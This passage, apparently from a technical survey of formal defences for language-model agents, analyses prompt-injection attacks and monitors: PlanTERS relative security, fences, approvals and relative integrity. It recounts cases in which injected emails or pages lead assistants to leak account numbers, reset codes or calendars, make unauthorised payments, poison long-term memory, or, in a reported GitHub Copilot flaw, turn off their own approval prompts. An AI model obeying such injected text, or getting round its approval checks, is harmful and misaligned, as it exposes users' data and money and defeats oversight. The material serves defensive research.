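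Inspecting a skill before installing it may not settle whether it meets this standard. In one example, two versions of a mail skill send messages with the same code but give the model different written instructions for composing them. One version tells the model to use a fixed template, and the other tells it to copy in a password. If a reviewer has the same evidence about both versions, a sound reviewer cannot exempt either one from later checks.

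PACE checks each tool call just before it runs. It looks for recorded paths from secrets or untrusted content to a dangerous effect and tries to cut them, often by blocking the call. It also compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's request. Its guarantee covers only recorded paths, so PACE can miss a paraphrased secret or a tool's hidden side effect. An observer may also learn something from a refusal.

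The experiments used a more permissive version than the one the main guarantee covers. This version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the permission check approves it. Across eight benchmarks and three models, it had or tied for the lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons. Its task completion rate was at most about three percentage points below that of an undefended agent.

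Li and colleagues also tested the two checks separately on a smaller set of cases with one model, Qwen-3.8-27B. Either check alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 37.4% to zero, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 13.6% with the path check and to 64.6% with the permission check. On these tasks, knowing what the user had authorised was much more useful than knowing where data had come from.

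They also adapted FIDES to the web-agent benchmark WASP, where attacks succeeded 23.81–40.48% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 4.76–19.05% for undefended agents. FIDES relies on labels and policies written for the tools at hand, so this may reflect a poor adaptation more than a flaw in the design. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the AgentDojo result carries over to other settings.

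### Why one run is not enough

A monitor can detect many violations by watching a single run. For example, one trace is enough to show that an agent read the customer list and then emailed it to a supplier. Noninterference relates several runs, so a monitor cannot detect a violation of it from one run alone. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, a tutorial, explains that outlawing particular behaviours cannot capture security properties of this kind. Researchers call a property that relates several runs a hyperproperty.

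*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. In one run, a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same slot contains a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free in both runs, so either offer is acceptable. The problem is that the assistant's choice depended on why she was busy.

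Noninterference requires any two runs with the same request and the same authorised information to disclose the same thing. A single run always satisfies this rule on its own, because there is no second run to compare it with. So a monitor that sees one run at a time, however capable it is, can avoid false alarms only by never raising an alarm. If it catches some violations, it must also flag some runs that are acceptable on their own.

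The researchers illustrated this with nine language models as judges. When the judges saw one step of a run at a time, eight of them approved every step in all 30 tests, and the ninth blocked a step in three tests. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 tests, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

Comparing two runs is inconclusive if the agent behaves randomly. An assistant that picks a free slot at random might offer different slots in the two runs without leaking anything. A tester has to compare many runs to see whether the reason affects the probabilities, and no finite sample can rule out a small effect for every possible agent.

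Results also depend on how the tester measures disclosure. Pandey and colleagues at first found an apparent leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but when they read the replies, they saw that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their program had been counting a word that happened to appear in different phrasings. After they corrected this, they found no leaks in 80 trials.

To catch such leaks, a developer can accept false alarms, test the agent in advance with different secrets, or compare runs during use. It may be simpler to prevent the leak by giving the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy times. This approach resembles secure multi-execution, which *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes as running a program several times at different security levels.

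If only one run is available, a monitor can try to construct another for comparison. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) provides a general framework for this. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) uses a rough version for language agents. It replaces an untrusted source with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the same tool call. The answer is a prediction, and its confidence is the model's own estimate.

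In Alice's case, the judge should conclude that the assistant would not have contacted the stranger's website without the stranger's email. But if the assistant books a restaurant table from a shared to-do list, the judge should also conclude that it would not have made the booking without the list.

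## Security relative to an agent that never obeys injected instructions

Replacing an email with a neutral placeholder removes its legitimate influence along with any attack. Dongol's November 2026 framework, PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), keeps the email and instead compares the deployed agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same runtime monitor but reads untrusted content as data and never obeys it. The deployed agent is relatively secure if any two secrets an attacker can tell apart through it could also be told apart through the reference agent.

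The reference agent serves as a disclosure policy. Declassification, the usual way to relax noninterference, permits the disclosures a user wants, but someone has to write down what each task may release. In PlanTERS, a task may release whatever it would release if the model never obeyed an injection.

### The origin in processor security

To save time, a modern processor may predict the result of a check, such as whether a number is small enough to use as an array index, and run ahead before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. In Spectre attacks, the attacker causes a wrong prediction that leads the processor to access secret data, then infers the data from how quickly later reads finish.

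*SPECTECTOR* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2018) defines a program as secure against speculative execution attacks if the processor's guessing reveals nothing that ordinary execution with the same inputs would not reveal. *Relative security* (Dongol, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) loosens this comparison by allowing the ordinary execution to use a different input.

*Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of that paper, uses a short program to show why the difference matters. The program takes a number and reads the first entry of a secret array if the number is below 2. If an attacker supplies 3, the processor can wrongly guess that the check will pass and read the entry anyway. But the attacker could have caused the same read without any guessing by supplying 1, so the wrong guess revealed nothing new.

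In PlanTERS, an agent that may obey an email corresponds to the guessing processor, and the reference agent to ordinary execution. Processors also have a fence, an instruction that makes them settle a check before continuing, and the agent's equivalent is a monitor rule that withdraws tools. The analogy fails on placement, because a processor fence can go just before the code that would leak, but an injection supplies the leaking call itself, and the model may make that call at any time after reading it.

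### The two agents and the definition

PlanTERS covers plan-then-execute agents. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, and a trusted interpreter then runs the plan. The plan can contain branches and loops, and the model does the steps that need language, such as summarising an email. The monitor decides every tool call and every read of untrusted content.

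The deployed agent also follows this plan, but its model may obey an instruction in something it has read. The agent then makes an injected call in place of the next step and resumes the plan afterwards. The arguments of the injected call can include anything in the agent's memory.

The secrets of a run $\tau$ are the values the agent reads from trusted sources. Let $\mathit{Act}(\tau)$ be the attacker's actions (here, the untrusted content the agent reads) and $\mathit{Obs}(\tau)$ what the attacker observes. Two runs $\tau$ and $\tau'$ leak the difference between their secrets if the attacker did the same thing in both and saw different results:

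$$\mathit{leak}(\tau, \tau') \iff \mathit{Act}(\tau) = \mathit{Act}(\tau') \land \mathit{Obs}(\tau) \neq \mathit{Obs}(\tau').$$

Let $O$ be the deployed agent with its monitor and $V$ the reference with the same monitor. Dongol's Definition 4.1 makes $O$ relatively secure if, for all completed runs $\tau$ and $\tau'$ of $O$,

$$\mathit{leak}(\tau, \tau') \Rightarrow \exists\, \pi, \pi' \in \mathit{Runs}_V:\ \mathit{leak}(\pi, \pi') \land \pi \approx \tau \land \pi' \approx \tau',$$

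where $\pi \approx \tau$ means that the two runs start with the same memory and trusted inputs and read the same secrets. The two reference runs must use the same email as each other, but it need not be the email that the deployed agent read.

### Alice's summary with and without a fence

In the first version of Alice's case, which Dongol calls Leaky Summariser, the plan has three steps: read her account number, read the stranger's email and prepare a summary. The monitor lets the agent use the web-fetching tool throughout. To apply the definition, we compare two runs with the same email and different account numbers, here two invented ones:

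| | Account number 1111 | Account number 2222 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed agent, no fence | The stranger sees a request containing 1111 | The stranger sees a request containing 2222 |
| Deployed agent, with fence | The stranger sees nothing | The stranger sees nothing |
| Reference agent | The stranger sees nothing | The stranger sees nothing |

Without a fence, the two runs leak the difference between the numbers. No email can make the reference agent reproduce this leak, because its plan never contacts anything outside, so the unfenced agent is insecure.

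In Fenced Summariser, the monitor keeps a set $C$ of tools that the agent may use. When the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor removes the fetching tool:

$$C \leftarrow C \setminus \{\mathit{Fetch}\}.$$

The model may still obey the email and request the stranger's page, but the monitor denies the request and the stranger sees nothing. The agent is now secure in the relative sense, even though its model is as easy to hijack as before. Alice still gets her summary, since the plan never needed to fetch anything.

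### Intended disclosure and leaks

In the Meeting Reply example, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger's email tells the assistant to send the calendar without asking for a meeting, and the model obeys. The stranger can then distinguish one possible calendar from another. But the agent still counts as secure relative to the reference agent, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent send the same calendar.

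The assistant still broke Alice's rule, because it sent her calendar to someone who had not asked for a meeting. Relative security depends on what an injection adds to the attacker's knowledge, so an agent can satisfy it while taking an action that nobody authorised.

In Reset Code, the assistant also holds a private reset code from another task, and the stranger's email tells it to include the code in its reply. The reference agent would not send that code whatever the email said, so the assistant fails. The assistant passes in Meeting Reply, but only for one injection, and a different injection can still make an agent that knows more leak information.

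Relative security limits only what injections add, so a developer must also check what the plan discloses by itself. Let $\delta$ be a function that returns the part of the secrets that the plan may disclose, such as the calendar. The reference discloses at most $\delta$ if any two runs with the same attacker actions and the same value of $\delta$ produce the same observations. Dongol proves that if the reference meets this limit, a relatively secure agent does too. The developer can therefore check the limit on the reference, which never obeys injected instructions.

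### The three axes of the attacker

Each verdict in PlanTERS holds for a stated attacker, whom Dongol describes along three axes.

- Observation is what the attacker sees. An event-level attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach visible tools. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens. An attacker "with views" may also see which requests the monitor refuses, or which of the attacker's own pages the agent reads.
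- Control is how the model departs from the plan. The attacker chooses a parser, which determines what content the model treats as an instruction and what call it asks for, and an oracle, which determines when the model obeys. The oracle is a schedule fixed in advance.
- Injection is what an obeyed instruction can do. It can make one tool call, run a whole program, or corrupt an answer from a second model that has no tools.

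A proof that covers every parser and oracle does not depend on how well the developer trained the model. A defence that relies only on instructing the model cannot be proved secure in this way. Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it. Since the attacker may choose a model that ignores the marks, spotlighting fails unless we assume that the model follows this instruction.

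The third axis can also change whether an agent counts as secure. In Poisoned Variable, the plan reads an email and sends its text back to the sender. An injected program makes no calls and only replaces the stored text with a secret. The plan then sends the secret to the sender. A fence on the fetching tool doesn't prevent this. The agent is secure if it runs such programs in a sandbox that discards their changes, provided the programs make no calls or reads.

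### Approvals and timing

User approval can fail as a safeguard when it isn't tied to a specific message. In Tool Approval, the assistant repeatedly reads an email, gets Alice's approval for a reply and sends it. Her approval lets the next message go out, whatever it contains. If the model obeys an instruction in the email after she approves the reply but before the plan sends it, the model can send private data instead. That message uses up her approval, so the monitor blocks the reply she approved.

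In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text. The injected call tries to send some private data $s$, and the monitor allows it only if $s$ happens to equal the approved reply:

| | $s$ differs from the approved reply | $s$ equals the approved reply |
|---|---|---|
| Injected call | The monitor denies it | The monitor allows it |
| Planned call | The monitor allows it | The monitor denies it, because the approval is spent |
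| What reaches the attacker | The approved reply | The approved reply, one step earlier |

An event-level attacker sees the same message in both cases, so the agent is secure at that level. A step-level attacker notices that the message came early and learns that $s$ equals the reply. The reference agent always sends the reply at the planned step, so the agent is insecure at the step level.

Security against the step-level attacker does not imply security against the event-level one. The step-level definition compares two runs only if they have the same length and their reads occur at the same points. If a secret determines whether the agent takes an extra internal step, the definition never compares runs with different values of that secret, so it can miss a leak that the event-level definition catches.

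The event-level definition also misses some leaks, because it compares only runs with the same number of visible calls between reads. Suppose an injection tells the agent to fetch a permitted page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The attacker can learn the secret from whether a request arrives. The step-level definition counts this as a leak, but the event-level definition does not, because the two runs contain different numbers of visible calls.

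### Seven deployment assumptions

The proofs apply to a real agent only if its software meets seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan | A model that can skip or alter steps |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call goes through the monitor, one at a time | A browser that the monitor does not control |
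| Mediated reads | The monitor decides on a read before the content reaches the model | A program that loads the email first and checks afterwards |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect the attacker can see | An error message that reaches the attacker |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | A chat window that loads an image from the attacker's server |
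| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content | Long-term memory |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources that the plan treats as trusted | A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders |

A test program that checks every call before running it, as AgentDojo's can, meets the second and third conditions. Silent denials may be harder to use in products, because users will probably want to know why a request was refused. Modeling an attacker who can see refusals requires the third kind of observation in the list of axes, and some agents that pass without it then fail.

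### The fence theorem

Three examples show when a plan must call a lock that blocks the tool for sending messages. Late Fence reads the email, then a secret, and then locks, so an injected call can send the secret out before the lock. Middle Fence reads the email, locks, and then reads the secret, but it can still leak whatever was in memory at the start. Early Fence locks before reading the email and is secure for every parser and oracle, as long as each injection is a single call.

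The fence theorem generalises this. Let $R$ be the set of tools that the monitor withdraws when the agent first reads untrusted content. The conditions are:

1. Every instruction that the model might obey calls a tool in $R$.
2. No later trusted input gives back a tool in $R$.
3. An obeyed instruction makes just one call, and the times at which the model obeys are set before the run.

Under these conditions, the agent is relatively secure at the event level on finite runs, whatever its plan.

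The proof matches each run of the deployed agent to a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, emails and observations, which is more than the definition requires. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instructions to obey. After that read, the monitor denies every injected call without changing its own state, and the reference agent waits during those steps. Every other step is the same for both agents.

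An assistant that handles one request after another may need its tools back. In Stale Loop, the monitor returns the sending tool each time the user sends a new report. An old email is still in the model's context at that point, and the model obeys it. A session fence returns the tools only when the agent starts a new session. For loops that never end, the theorem also requires that the model eventually stop obeying injected instructions, since otherwise the plan might never resume.

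The fence also blocks the plan's own calls to the tools in $R$. An assistant cannot reply to an email it has read if the monitor has withdrawn the sending tool. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that denies every call passes trivially, so developers need to measure task completion separately.

### The 25 cases

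Of the 25 small agents Dongol judged, ten are secure and nine leak. The verdict on the other six depends on what the attacker sees, how the model behaves or whether an injected program's changes persist. Six of the ten secure verdicts cover only the attacks in the example, so the same design may not stop other injections.

Some of the cases test defences that developers already use:

| Agent | Design | Verdict |
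|---|---|---|
| Budget First | The plan uses its one permitted message before reading the email | Secure against any injected message |
| Budget Race | The plan reads the email first, and an injected message can use up the limit | Leaks |
| Untagged Dual LLM | A second model without tools drafts a reply from the email and the user's private notes | Leaks, because the draft can quote the notes |
| Tagged Dual LLM | The monitor also blocks any message derived from the notes | Secure if refused requests stay hidden, but it blocks honest replies too |
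| Tagged Branch | The second model's answer determines whether the plan sends 1 or 0 | Leaks |

Tagged Branch is a useful test of label tracking. Both 1 and 0 are public constants, so every message passes the label check, but a hijacked agent can reveal something about the notes by choosing between them. This agent satisfies explicit secrecy, the property FIDES enforces, but not relative security, because the reference agent's answer depends only on the email.

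Dongol also modelled three reported attacks. One is the GitHub case that Willison describes, in which a public issue led an agent to publish private data. Withdrawing the tool that publishes changes stops the leak, but it also stops the agent from proposing a fix when the user wants one. Another is SpAIware, in which a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. In the model, the monitor does not count loading the memory as an untrusted read, so later sessions begin with the instruction in place and the tools available. Treating the memory as untrusted prevents this. The framework cannot assess the alternative of trusting the memory and restricting what the agent writes to it, because it does not model how writes change memory.

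Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole theory and all the cases, so a mistake in the proofs is very unlikely. But it cannot check whether the small agents resemble the ones that companies deploy. The development has about 31,600 lines and builds on an earlier library, *Relative Security*. Anthropic's Claude Code helped write the theorems and proofs.

### Distinguishing secrets and learning them

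The definition limits which pairs of secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how much the attacker learns from one input. Suppose the secret is a six-digit code, and the plan lets a stranger submit one guess and receive a "yes" or "no". The definition still allows an injection to make the deployed agent send the whole code.

The deployed agent passes this test because a stranger can tell any two codes apart through the reference agent by guessing one of them, so every leak from the deployed agent has a counterpart in the reference. But a single guess through the reference has a one in a million chance of being right, while the injection reveals the code every time.

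Derrick and colleagues had already found this problem with a password check in ordinary software, and they call their own definition's result "problematic". Meeting Reply passes because a different input can be chosen for the reference, and the same freedom lets the reference guess the password correctly.

Dongol offers a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference's input must be a fixed function of the attacker's input and cannot depend on the secrets. The reference can then make only one guess, which cannot distinguish two codes that both differ from it, so the agent fails the stricter version. The fence theorem's proof also establishes this stricter property.

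Under relative security, removing a permission can also turn a secure agent into an insecure one, even though the attacker learns no more than before. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the stranger by design, and an injection makes the agent send the same secret through a web request. The agent counts as secure because the reference reveals the secret too. If the developer then withdraws the sending tool, the reference reveals nothing, so the web request counts as a leak.

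### Hijacking without a leak

PlanTERS does not cover attacks that make an agent do something harmful without revealing a secret. In one AgentDojo task, a bill contains an injected instruction to also send money to the attacker. The attacker learns nothing new from the payment, so an agent that makes it still counts as relatively secure.

Later the same month, Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, extended the comparison to what an agent does. Let $\mathit{TE}(\tau)$ be the ordered record of the trusted inputs and effects in a run, such as payments and messages, and $T(\tau)$ the trusted inputs alone. An agent has relative integrity if, for all its runs $\tau$ and $\tau'$,

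$$T(\tau) = T(\tau') \land \mathit{TE}(\tau) \neq \mathit{TE}(\tau') \Rightarrow \exists\, \pi \in \mathit{Runs}_V:\ \mathit{TE}(\pi) = \mathit{TE}(\tau),$$

where the reference run $\pi$ again starts with the same memory and trusted inputs as $\tau$. If untrusted content can change what the agent does, the reference must be able to do each of the same things after reading some content of its own.

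Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The agent fails the test if it obeys an injected instruction to make a second payment, because the reference agent pays only once. But it passes if the injection makes it pay someone else instead of Bob, because an ordinary invoice could have named that person. The user could reasonably object, but under this definition the fault lies in the plan to pay whoever the invoice names, and the remedy is to change that plan.

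Leaks and hijacks can occur separately, as Dongol's models of three attacks show:

| Attack | Relative security | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo bill that requests an extra payment | Holds | Fails |
| EchoLeak, in which Microsoft 365 Copilot put a user's data into an image address | Fails | Holds |
| A 2025 flaw that let GitHub Copilot turn off its own approval prompts and run a command | Holds | Fails |

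A fence restores both properties in all three cases, but in the first case it also stops the agent from paying the legitimate bill. Limiting payments to the user's known billers is less disruptive, but it does not prevent the agent from paying one of them twice.

An agent can have both properties and still be vulnerable. In another of Dongol's examples, a support desk uses a language model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and releases the order details if the check passes. One deceptive email can make the model accept any customer. Relative security holds because the reference also reveals whether a guessed credential is right. Relative integrity holds because an honest customer would get the same reply.

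Dongol therefore adds relative robustness, which requires the same pair of reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The support desk fails this requirement because no single email gets the reference to release the details for two different credentials. Comparing the credential in ordinary code fixes the problem. Dongol also replayed recorded answers from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard an account. One short input got past 43 of the 77 suitable defences that players had tried it on.

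### Deployments outside the framework

PlanTERS does not cover agents whose model chooses each call after seeing the last result. This is the largest group it excludes, and it includes the basic agent loop and the coding and web agents that work this way. These agents have no fixed plan, so there is no reference to compare them with. The verdicts on Alice's assistant apply only if a planner has fixed its steps beforehand.

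Rebuilding such an agent around a fixed plan can make it much less useful. CaMeL, which fixes its program in advance, completed none of AgentDyn's tasks.

PlanTERS also excludes tools whose reply depends on the call. In the framework, a call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and outside content arrives through separate reads. It therefore does not cover an attacker who runs a search engine, sees the agent's query, which may contain private data, and chooses the results accordingly. It also excludes systems in which several agents exchange messages.

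The formal model also excludes agents, including some with a fixed plan, whose decision to obey an injected instruction depends on a secret or on the monitor's responses. A real language model may well have the secret in its context when it reads the email. This probably matters little behind a complete fence, where the monitor denies every injected call, but it could matter more for defences that let some through.

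Many business deployments may come fairly close to having a fixed plan. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 case studies used workflows people had laid out in advance, and 68% of deployed agents surveyed ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. But some of those workflows let the agent retrieve information through tool calls. If an outsider can see the agent's queries and choose what comes back, the agent falls outside PlanTERS even though its steps are fixed.
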